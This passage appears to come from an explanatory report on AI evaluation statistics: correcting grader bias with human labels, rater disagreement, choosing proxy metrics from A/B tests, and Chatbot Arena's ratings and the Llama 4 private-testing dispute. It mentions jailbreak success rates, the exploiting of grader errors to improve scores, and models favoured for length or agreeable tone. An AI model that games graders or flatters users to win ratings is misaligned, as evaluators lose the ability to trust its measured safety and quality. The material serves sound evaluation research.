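With 500 human labels for each model, 9,500 other grader scores and the best weights, the 95% interval for the difference between the two models is about 5 points wide. The grader alone gave an interval less than 2 points wide, but that interval excluded the true difference of zero. The human labels alone would give an interval more than 7 points wide.

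If the correction uses a fresh random sample of human labels, developers and attackers also gain nothing on average by exploiting the grader's errors, because any change in the grader's error changes the correction by the same amount in the other direction. Mazeika and colleagues found that observed success rates fell as models wrote longer replies, which Chouldechova and colleagues think could be due to grader error. If so, a developer could improve its score without the correction by making harmful replies longer. Without the correction, a researcher promoting a new attack also has an incentive to use a grader that raises many false alarms.

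### Why a grader saves at most about half the labels

In principle, a grader whose scores correlate closely enough with human labels could replace almost all human labelling. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can't happen when the grader is no better than the model it judges. In that case, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many scores the grader produces.

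The proof assumes that humans and the grader both give yes-or-no scores, and that the evaluator picks replies for labelling uniformly at random. It also assumes that the grader agrees with the human label at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task. In a safety test, success means giving a safe reply, so if a model is safe 99% of the time, the limit applies to any grader that disagrees with the human label on 1% to 50% of replies.

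Suppose the model gives 100 harmful replies in 10,000 and the grader makes 100 mistakes. The most useful grader with that many mistakes catches all the harmful replies and flags 100 harmless ones, so half of its flags are wrong. Its squared correlation with the human labels is just under 0.5, which makes each human label used with the grader worth just under two used without it. A grader that flags nothing also makes 100 mistakes, so it too agrees with people 99% of the time, but it saves no human labels. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a grader is useful.

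When the grader makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises in proportion. If it makes half as many, a label can be worth up to four. This suggests that graders will save less as models become safer. In the earlier example, the first model gave harmful replies 10% of the time, and a label was worth 3.6. If training reduced that rate to 1% and the grader's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a label would be worth only 1.4.

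Dorner and colleagues also calculated the most human labels a grader could save on real data. On MMLU and on expert comparisons of chatbot answers, a human label used with the grader was almost always worth less than two human labels alone, and often much less. The exception was when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. It raised a label's value slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model that was 5% less accurate, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

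Later methods mostly avoid the limit by changing the conditions it depends on. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of reply on which the grader predicts them poorly. Suppose a grader is wrong on 1% of ordinary replies and 30% of an unusual kind that makes up a tenth of the total, and that misses and false alarms are equally common within each group. The best plan is to take about 38% of the human labels from the unusual replies, which gives the same precision as nearly twice as many labels sampled uniformly. However, the evaluator must be able to identify the unusual replies in advance. Even when Dorner and colleagues divided replies into groups this way, adding a leading grader rarely did more than double the effective number of human labels.

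*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a grader's detection and false-alarm rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of reply. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses no human labels. It combines at least three imperfect graders and infers each one's error rates from the pattern of their disagreements. The graders' mistakes must be unrelated after accounting for the true label and observed features of the reply, such as how hard it is to judge. Language models trained on similar text may well misjudge the same unusual replies in the same way, and the method would then count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. A small random sample of human labels would show whether this was happening.

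### When people disagree about the label

All these corrections make the estimate match the human labels, but people disagree about what is harmful. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, and careless raters have detection and false-alarm rates, as automated graders do. If a model gives harmful replies 1% of the time, human raters who catch 95% of them and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones will report a rate of almost 3%. Several independent ratings of each reply would reduce this error.

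A more difficult kind of disagreement arises when one careful rater finds two answers reasonable. A reply might be harmful if the user is a teenager but harmless if the user is a nurse, and the instructions may not specify which to assume. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that forcing raters to choose one answer in such cases discards information that collecting more of the same kind of data cannot restore.

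Suppose 60% of raters call a reply harmful and 40% call it harmless. This could mean that 60% think it is definitely harmful and 40% think it definitely isn't. It could also mean that 20% think it is definitely harmful and the other 80% could accept either answer, and split evenly when they have to choose. The recorded answers are the same in both cases, but a company that wants to block anything a person could reasonably consider harmful would see 60% support for blocking in the first case and 100% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover raters' actual views only if the instructions cover every such case, for instance by requiring raters to choose "maybe" when both answers seem reasonable.

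Graders also resolve these cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, prompting each for a single answer and, separately, for every reasonable answer. They estimated how often a model that gave the negative answer would also accept the positive one. On one task, judging whether summaries were fluent, this rate ranged from 10% to 53% across models. Two graders can therefore accept the same answers as reasonable and still give opposite verdicts.

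Judging graders by how well they agree with people's forced choices can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong one. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices and Mistral Small came seventh of eight. Measured against all the answers people would have accepted, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. The existing human ratings contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer. They varied that assumption over the range they had seen in the graders. The 30% figure shows how large the error can be under plausible assumptions, but nobody has yet measured it directly in people. When few people would have accepted a second answer, some measures based on forced choices worked nearly as well.

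The easiest remedy is to tell raters how to settle doubtful cases. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable, which takes more effort. Evaluators who already have many forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use that sample to adjust the rest. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to choose graders almost as well as with complete data.

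For a jailbreak test, ratings of this kind would let an evaluator publish a range. If people consider 80 of 1,000 replies definitely harmful and another 60 harmful on some reasonable reading, the attack success rate is between 8% and 14%, before allowing for sampling noise. More labels will reduce the noise at each end of the range, but only a decision about which harms matter can close the gap between the ends.

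Stricter instructions can also reduce disagreement among raters by making them measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that a reply is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Every rater and grader could apply it without error, but it has nothing to do with safety. A rule that counts any reply without a refusal as harmful is much less absurd, but it also makes labels more consistent by leaving out part of what people disagreed about.

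## Choosing a proxy metric from past product experiments

Human labels are themselves a proxy when the target is what people do after the conversation ends. A rater can judge whether a chatbot's reply or a film recommendation looks good, but the company running the service wants to know whether people will still be using it months later. Online services usually test changes with A/B tests, randomised experiments in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Many call the long-term outcome they care about their north star metric. It barely changes in a single test, so teams often rely on clicks, which change clearly but may mislead them about the long-term outcome.

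Suppose that 90% of users come back each month and a good change would raise this by 0.1 percentage points. A test needs about 1.4 million users per group to detect the improvement, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for laboratory trials. If the same change raises the share of users who click from 20% to 21%, about 26,000 per group are enough to detect that increase.

Unlike most AI evaluators, these companies have records of hundreds of past tests that measured both the proxy and the target. Researchers at Google and Netflix have worked out how to choose a proxy from such records.

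### How good is a proxy?

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the target. Let T be the true effect of a change on the target and P its true effect on the proxy. Both vary from one change to the next, with a correlation of ρ. The test measures P + e, where e is noise with variance s. The noise has nothing to do with T, so it leaves the covariance alone and only adds to the variance of the measured effect:

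correlation = Cov(T, P) / √(Var(T) × (Var(P) + s)) = ρ / √(1 + s/Var(P))

Squaring this gives a more convenient version:

proxy quality = ρ² / (1 + noise variance/signal variance)

The signal variance is Var(P). The squared version is the share of the variation in true target effects that a linear function of the measured proxy can predict. It has the same form as the surplus formula for bonuses, with ρ² in place of cos²θ.

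A larger test reduces the noise variance but does not change ρ. If a target's signal variance is 0.25 times its noise variance in a test of ordinary size, using the target directly gives ρ = 1 and a quality of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. A proxy with ρ = 0.7 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 has a quality of 0.49/1.25, or 0.39. The table also gives the chance that the measured effect has the right sign, assuming effects are normally distributed around zero.

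| | Target alone | Proxy alone | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 0.20 (right sign 65%) | 0.39 (72%) | 0.47 (74%) |
| 16 times the users | 0.80 (85%) | 0.48 (74%) | 0.83 (87%) |

With 16 times the data, the team should look at the target directly instead of the proxy. The switch comes at about 3.4 times the ordinary test size. The proxy's quality can't exceed 0.49, however large the test.

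The last column combines both metrics, assuming for simplicity that their noise is independent. When the two are scaled so that their true effects vary equally, the target gets 21% of the weight in the ordinary test and 75% in the large one. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) recommends this kind of weighted average and applies it to 15 experiments at Netflix. The blend had higher estimated returns than either metric alone. Deciding by clicks alone also beat using plays alone at every test size in the data, so a company may never run a test large enough to reach the reversal.

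### Shared users and shared noise

The formula needs the correlation between true effects, but a company's records contain only measured effects. The correlation between measured effects across past tests can't simply be substituted, because the same users supply both metrics. If the group that gets the new version happens to include more enthusiasts, the test will show more clicks and more long-term use even if the change did nothing. Over many tests, these chance differences between groups make the two measured effects rise and fall together.

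Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated tests in which the true effects have a correlation of only 0.2. The noise has twice the variance of the true effects, and the noise in one metric has a correlation of 0.7 with the noise in the other. The measured correlation is then

(0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) = 0.53

They call the example exaggerated, but many of the real proxies they examined had noise correlations of about 0.6 with the target. If the true correlation were −0.3, the same noise would produce a measured correlation of +0.37, and the company would adopt a proxy that tends to move in the opposite direction from the target. Adding more tests of the same size would make the measured correlation more precise without correcting the error.

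Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, correct this by subtraction. Say that each test has n users in two equal groups, and that Ω describes how the metrics vary and move together from one user to another. Each group's average has noise of 2Ω/n, so the difference between the groups has noise of 4Ω/n. On average,

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + 4Ω/n

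A company can estimate Ω accurately from its whole user base and subtract the last term. In the simulated example, this subtraction lowers the covariance from 1.6 to 0.2 and each variance from 3 to 1, which recovers the true correlation of 0.2.

The analyst can also randomly split the users in each test into two halves and measure the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on the target in the other. Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so the shared noise averages out. To estimate the variance of the true effects on clicks, the analyst multiplies the click effects from the two halves. Bibaut and colleagues use a less wasteful version, called a jackknife, that pairs each user's result with an effect estimated from everyone else in the test. Unlike their subtraction method, it doesn't require Ω to be the same in every test, but it is slow with millions of users.

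Bibaut and colleagues measured the size of the problem in 96 Netflix comparisons between a new version and an old one. They plotted the effect on a long-term metric against the effect on a short-term one, and the slope was about 50% steeper when they cut each test down to 1 million users than with 15 million. Subtraction typically removed about 63% of the error in the covariance. To calculate that error, though, they treated their own corrected estimate from the full-sized tests as the truth, so the result is better evidence that the method is consistent across test sizes than that it is right. Their simulations, where they knew the true effects, support its accuracy more directly.

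### What the methods achieved at Google

Tripuraneni and colleagues tried their method on 307 tests of a recommendation system, each with about 1 million to 100 million users. They combined three proxies that experts had picked, with weights that depended on the size of the test. In small tests, most of the weight went to a steadier metric, and in large ones it shifted to a noisier metric that was better aligned with the target.

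They judged the results on tests they had not used to fit the weights. The proxy score in the table is the number of tests in which the proxy and the target both moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved in opposite directions, all divided by the number in which the target moved significantly.

| Metric | Tests with a significant effect | Proxy score | Quality, unsquared | Quality, squared |
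|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Combination from an earlier method | 18% | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Proxy 1 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Proxy 2 | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Proxy 3 | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The new combination is the best of the five on quality, but it predicts only about 9% of the variation in true target effects. If effects are normally distributed around zero, it has the right sign about 60% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier method. A team that launches a change only when the proxy moves clearly will get the sign right more often, but it will pass over many changes.

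In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) score each weighted combination of metrics on its sensitivity, which is how often it moves significantly, and on its correlation with the long-term north star. They keep only the Pareto optimal combinations, which no other combination beats on both counts, and let the team choose among them. Their north star was the number of daily active users, averaged over the last seven days of a 30-day test. Across 70 metrics and more than 300 tests, more sensitive metrics generally had a weaker correlation with it.

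The team used one such proxy in more than 500 later tests over six months. It changed significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When long-term daily use changed significantly, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time and the short-term north star 41%. The proxy never changed significantly in the opposite direction to long-term use. In other analyses, Zito and colleagues had seen such opposite changes, but in less than 1% of experiments.

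That record is weaker evidence than it looks. Zito and colleagues used the raw correlation, which they acknowledge makes it hard to tell shared noise from shared effects. The proxy and the north star also came from the same users in the later tests, so some of their agreement may be due to chance.

The figure of less than 1% also makes disagreement look rarer because it includes experiments that couldn't reveal one. In a simulated example from Zito and colleagues, the proxy and the north star both move significantly in 113 of 1,000 tests, and disagree in three. Those three are 0.3% of all the tests but 2.7% of the tests that could reveal a disagreement. In another 296 tests, only the proxy moves significantly, and a proxy is meant for such cases. In Google's real data, the north star moved in the proxy's direction on average in these cases, which is a good reason to follow the proxy as a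 policy but doesn't show that any single launch was right.

Netflix has judged proxies by the launches they would lead to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses 123 past tests to estimate the total gain in the north star metric that each of several launch rules would have produced. The comparison favoured a new proxy, which Netflix adopted and had computed for 257 tests by the time of the paper. Analysts making this kind of comparison have to choose the launches with one set of users and measure the gains with another, so that changes that looked good by luck don't count as real gains.

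Zito and colleagues also advise companies to check that they need a proxy. A team can often get a clearer result on the north star metric by running a larger or longer test, or by counting only the users the change affected.

### When a correlated proxy points the wrong way

All these methods assume that the next change will resemble the past ones. Suppose past improvements to recommendations raised monthly use by 0.2% for every 1% rise in clicks. A designer then tries sensational headlines, which raise clicks by 2%, so the proxy predicts a 0.4% gain in monthly use. But the headlines also make readers feel cheated. Clicks don't measure this, and it lowers monthly use by 0.6%, for a net loss of 0.2%. Medical statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for the similar case in which a treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still harm the patient.

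A high correlation in the records doesn't rule this out. Suppose 90 of 100 past changes moved clicks and long-term use in the same direction, and the other ten, all headline changes, moved them in opposite directions. If all the effects are the same size and equally likely to be up or down, the correlation is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, even though the proxy is wrong about every headline change. Once the company rewards teams for clicks, they have a reason to propose more headline changes. The correlation falls to zero when these make up half of all proposals, and is negative when they make up more than half.

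Bibaut and colleagues describe the problem as a direct effect, one on the target that doesn't pass through the proxy. If direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the proxy, their subtraction method still correctly estimates how much of a change's benefit comes through the proxy. The sensational headlines break that condition, because the feature that raises clicks also puts readers off. Another of their estimators is more precise when there are no direct effects but badly biased when there are some. They suggest that comparing the two estimators could reveal direct effects, but leave that test to later work.

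A company can also check its proxy one kind of change at a time. For example, it could fit the weights without any headline tests and see how well they predict the results of those tests. For new kinds of changes, only measuring the target itself can show whether they work. Zito and colleagues recommend a long-term holdback, a group of users who get none of the changes launched because of the proxy. Comparing them with everyone else after some months shows whether the launches as a whole helped. Google caught some slightly harmful launches this way, and it refits its proxy every five or six months.

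### Is misalignment measurable at all?

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that measuring degrees of misalignment is "impossible in principle" for sufficiently complex objectives. LaCroix reasons that an evaluator would have to formalise the true objective to measure the gap between it and a proxy, and that people use proxies because they can't formalise it. An evaluator who could reliably measure the gap could also use that measure to design a better proxy, so LaCroix considers the attempt circular.

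The argument conflates specifying a target with observing it. Nobody can write a formula for what keeps people subscribing to a streaming service, but the service can count how many still subscribe a year later. With enough such counts from randomised tests, it can estimate ρ and the remaining error. It can then design a better proxy, as LaCroix says, and Google and Netflix have done so. The proxy remains imperfect because the observations arrive too late and are too noisy to decide each case, and they cover only the kinds of change already tried.

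An evaluator can measure a proxy's misalignment with its target if the target is observable at least sometimes, in a sample that represents the systems or changes being evaluated. The same approach works for AI systems. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) corrects a cheap automated grader with a small sample of trusted scores, much as evaluators can with human labels, and then checks whether the correction still holds for each new system. On 4,961 prompts and five systems, trusted scores for 5% of the answers were enough to rank pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time. The one adversarial system failed the check, so the method gave no estimate of its level. However, the trusted scores cost only 16 times as much as the cheap ones, and measuring a long-term outcome would usually cost far more.

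LaCroix's argument is stronger when the available target is itself a proxy. Someone may open an app every day and wish they didn't, and Google's correlations don't measure how often that happens. Google could ask a random sample of users some months later whether they were glad of the time they spent. But LaCroix also stresses that a system can be aligned with one group and misaligned with another, so any measured gap is relative to a particular group's target. And for a biological attack, evaluators can observe only the steps leading up to it.

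### Do offline AI evaluations predict product results?

Developers of AI products have begun to compare their offline evaluations, which they run before any user sees a change, with the results of later A/B tests. The closest match so far is in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which describes a model trained to predict whether a user will give a chatbot's reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions online. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Love reactions are also a short-term signal of the sort that companies use as a proxy, and according to the paper, long-term results such as retention can be much harder to predict.

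In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model scored proposed changes to a product. Its overall scores correlated at 0.67 with A/B test results, and its scores for correctness alone correlated at 0.74. Shared noise can't have inflated these figures as it does at Netflix, because the model's scores don't come from the users in the test. Noise in the A/B results would instead lower the correlation. If 80% of the variation in those results were real, a measured correlation of 0.74 would be about 0.83 without the noise.

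A language model that simulates users can predict the direction of an effect correctly but get its size wrong. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to predict how often a typical user would click on different versions of news headlines, using data from thousands of real tests. The predicted differences between versions recovered only 39% of the effect among people. If every effect shrank by the same factor, the ranking would already be right and dividing by 0.39 would correct the sizes, but if the factor depends on the kind of change, a team could pick the wrong version. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) works out when past human results can correct such predictions, and concludes that the necessary assumptions are hardest to justify where replacing people would be most useful.

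Offline scores can also measure quality accurately without showing whether users benefit. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) concerns short texts that tell viewers why a service has recommended a title. Automated graders that agreed well with people had approved the texts. The developers considered this approval necessary but not sufficient, so they ran a five-week test on tens of millions of members, comparing the explanations with no explanations. Viewing of unfamiliar titles rose by 0.2% and sessions in which people found something to play rose by 0.3%, effects too small for most tests of AI systems to detect.

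Evaluations can miss improvements too. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* describes how the coding company Qodo saw no gain on its own tests when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, although the model had become much better at longer tasks. Fixed prompts also miss changes in what users ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) makes this point formally. A benchmark scores two models on the same prompts, but in an A/B test the prompts depend on both the model and its users.

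A grader that is often wrong about single outputs can still be good at ranking systems. Mishler's *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* describes graders that assessed 25 versions of an agent on each of five tasks, with 50 runs per version. On the word game Wordle, the grader's score for a single run had a correlation of only 0.41 with success, but its average score for a version had a correlation of 0.96 with that version's success rate. On a business management task, the version-level correlation was 0.50, and the grader picked the better of two versions 64% of the time. The average scores and success rates came from the same runs, so a lucky set of runs could raise both, as with clicks and long-term use at Netflix. Grading half the runs and measuring success on the other half would remove that shared luck. The study also measured success by results that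 a program could check rather than by what customers did afterwards.

Developers who choose an evaluation after seeing the A/B results can easily find one that seems to have predicted them. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) prevents this by freezing the offline scores, and the rule that converts them into a predicted change in engagement, before any user in the test sees the new version.

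## A leaderboard built on users' votes

An A/B test compares versions of one company's product. People who want to compare chatbots from rival companies on ordinary users' requests often look at Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley and grew into a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By August 2026, its main ranking used more than 7.9 million votes and covered 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026).

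### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers, labelled A and B, from models that the site has picked. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation before choosing A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a developer's reputation can't influence it.

Counting each model's wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports players. It gives every AI model a rating, and the difference between two ratings, d, sets the chance that the first model wins:

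P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that the site calculates ratings by logistic regression, which picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of common opponents links them.

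Between evenly matched models, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points. A win rate based on n votes has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points, so a rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points and a 95% interval of about ±680/√n. This estimate ignores ties and uncertainty in the opponents' ratings, but it is close to the intervals in ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the rankings in mid-November 2026.

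| Model ("High" setting) | Rating | Votes | Published interval | 680/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 | 4,273 | ±10 | ±10.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 | 20,779 | ±5 | ±4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 84,375 | ±3 | ±2.3 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. A 4-point lead means Carbon would win 50.6% of the votes between the two. Even the model in 20th place, 39 points behind the leader, would win 44% of the votes in a matchup with it.

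Specialised rankings are noisier. In the October coding table in ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), models with about 900 to 1,400 votes had intervals of ±16 to ±20 points, and only 22 points separated first place from tenth.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing a very small fraction of the votes, chosen to have the largest effect, can change the top places. In the November table, removing about 50 of Gemini 4 Carbon's wins would erase its lead. Random sampling doesn't select votes by their effect, so the finding is more relevant to deliberate manipulation than to sampling noise.

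### What voters reward

Votes reflect real use better than exam questions do because people bring their own problems, including open-ended ones with no answer key. New prompts also arrive every day, which makes it harder to train a model on the test in advance. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed critique of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accept these advantages in principle but report that the prompts are more predictable than the daily supply of new ones suggests. Of the prompts they saw in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

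The visitors aren't typical users of AI either. Singh and colleagues note that software developers are overrepresented among them, and that one set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents.

In May 2026 Arena began to include votes from ordinary chats with a single model, 10% of which it had been turning into battles between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the prompts in these battles are longer and harder and come with earlier conversation attached. Voters in these battles also showed two new biases, favouring the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model they had already been talking to. The second is a differential bias that helps developers whose models visitors already use. Arena estimates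 both effects in the regression and removes them.

A more basic problem is that people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice a mistake. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In the same study, asking for separate ratings of different qualities instead of one overall verdict helped language-model graders, particularly with factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd's ratings.

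Li and colleagues measured the effect of style by adding answer length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists to the regression. They expressed the length difference as a share of the two answers' combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02, and 40 against 20 as 0.33. Length had by far the largest effect. When they controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

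Suppose two models are equally good and voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time. If one model always writes more, it will gain a 70-point lead. The regression can remove this lead because answer lengths vary between battles, which lets it estimate the effect of length separately from the effect of the model. But longer answers are sometimes better. A maths solution with its working is longer than a bare result and more likely to be right, so controlling for length takes away credit the model deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomized trials of length and formatting.

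Whether style counts as misalignment also depends on what the leaderboard is meant to measure. Clear formatting is part of what a user wants from a chatbot, but it isn't evidence that an answer is correct. Mehr News reports that in 2026 the site added a factuality measure that extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them.

Friendliness can win votes as well. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also controlled for the number of emojis and five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive. It found that tone affected both the rankings and the choices between individual answers, although answers with a positive tone might also be better. None of these features measures flattery directly, since a reply that politely agrees with a user's mistake may have a neutral tone and no emojis.

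### Private testing and Llama 4

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that some developers had tested many anonymous variants of a model and released only the one they preferred. They counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google tested on the main site between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images.

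In early April, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because the model seemed worse than those ranked below it. Meta had released a different version from the one on the leaderboard. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the public version, which did significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

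Developers also gain data from testing, because the site sends visitors' prompts to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the small company Reka. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

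To measure the effect of training on such data, they fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the site. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no examples from the site to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, the collection of school and professional questions, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

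"The Leaderboard Illusion" concludes that the gains are specific to the leaderboard. The MMLU scores are weak support for that, since a model could become much more helpful in conversation without learning any more law or chemistry. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language-model judge and no human votes. The experiment shows that developers with more of the site's data have an advantage on similar prompts, but we can't tell how much of that advantage would carry over to the site's votes or to use elsewhere.

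Removing models can distort the ranking too. The site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% of the time on the second. When most prompts shifted to the second task, removing D changed the final order of all four models. B's ranking still reflected its early wins over D, but not the losses it would likely have had later.

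### How selection turns noise into bias

Suppose a developer tests k variants that are all equally good and releases the one with the highest rating. Luck then biases the winner's rating upward, as it does a worst-category safety score. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the winner's expected rating exceeds its true level by

σ × expected maximum of k standard normal draws

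The expected maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. With σ = 347/√n, the gains in rating points are as follows.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 20,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 5 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 6 |

A gain of 13 points would have lifted the tenth-placed model in the November 2026 table to fourth. The bias also differs between developers, because a developer that tests only one variant gets no such gain. The bias grows as a developer tests more variants with the same number of votes each.

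LMArena's own estimate is close to the table's. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues give much larger but inconsistent figures from simulations. They say in one place that ten variants add about 100 points, and in another that 20 add about 50. By the formula above, these gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than the noise in a rating after 1,000 votes. LMArena says that the plot with the 100-point gain used an arbitrary variance.

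Singh and colleagues also submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is true, but a developer who chooses the higher score can still benefit from noise of this size.

Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest rating is partly useful. Suppose 27 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each gets 3,000 votes, so that σ is 6.3. Their measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 6.3²), or 11.8, and the winner's rating will be about 24 points above the average. On average, 17 of those points are real and 7 are luck. LMArena is therefore right that testing helps developers find their best models.

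A fresh test removes the 7-point gain if the site discards the old votes. If the site adds the new votes to the old ones, the gain shrinks only gradually. In the example with 27 equally good variants, a 13-point gain from 3,000 test votes would still be almost 8 points after 2,000 new votes and just under 2 points after 20,000.

Publishing every variant's score would also let readers remove the gain. With 27 equally good variants, the average score is an unbiased estimate of their common level. Where the variants differ, readers can move the winner's score part of the way back towards the average, keeping about 71% of its lead in the example with real differences. They can't do this if they see only the winner's score and don't know how many other variants there were.

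Neither remedy changes what voters reward. If the winning variant was popular because its answers were longer and more cheerful, new visitors will probably like it for the same reasons. Private testing can therefore help a developer find the variant that best exploits a style bias, and a fresh test would confirm that variant's win.

### LMArena's reply and the present rules

LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also said open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. Much of that dispute is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%.

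The company had first responded that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison was disappointed, because this doesn't prevent developers from choosing a model by its score and hiding the rest. The rule stops developers from advertising one variant's score while releasing another, as happened with Llama 4, but they make their selection earlier, when they decide which variant to release.

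Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, last updated on 30 April), still allows developers to test several variants of a model and see the results privately. If a developer releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new visitors have voted. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether earlier votes still count. If visitors can try a model on the site before its official release, the developer must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical.

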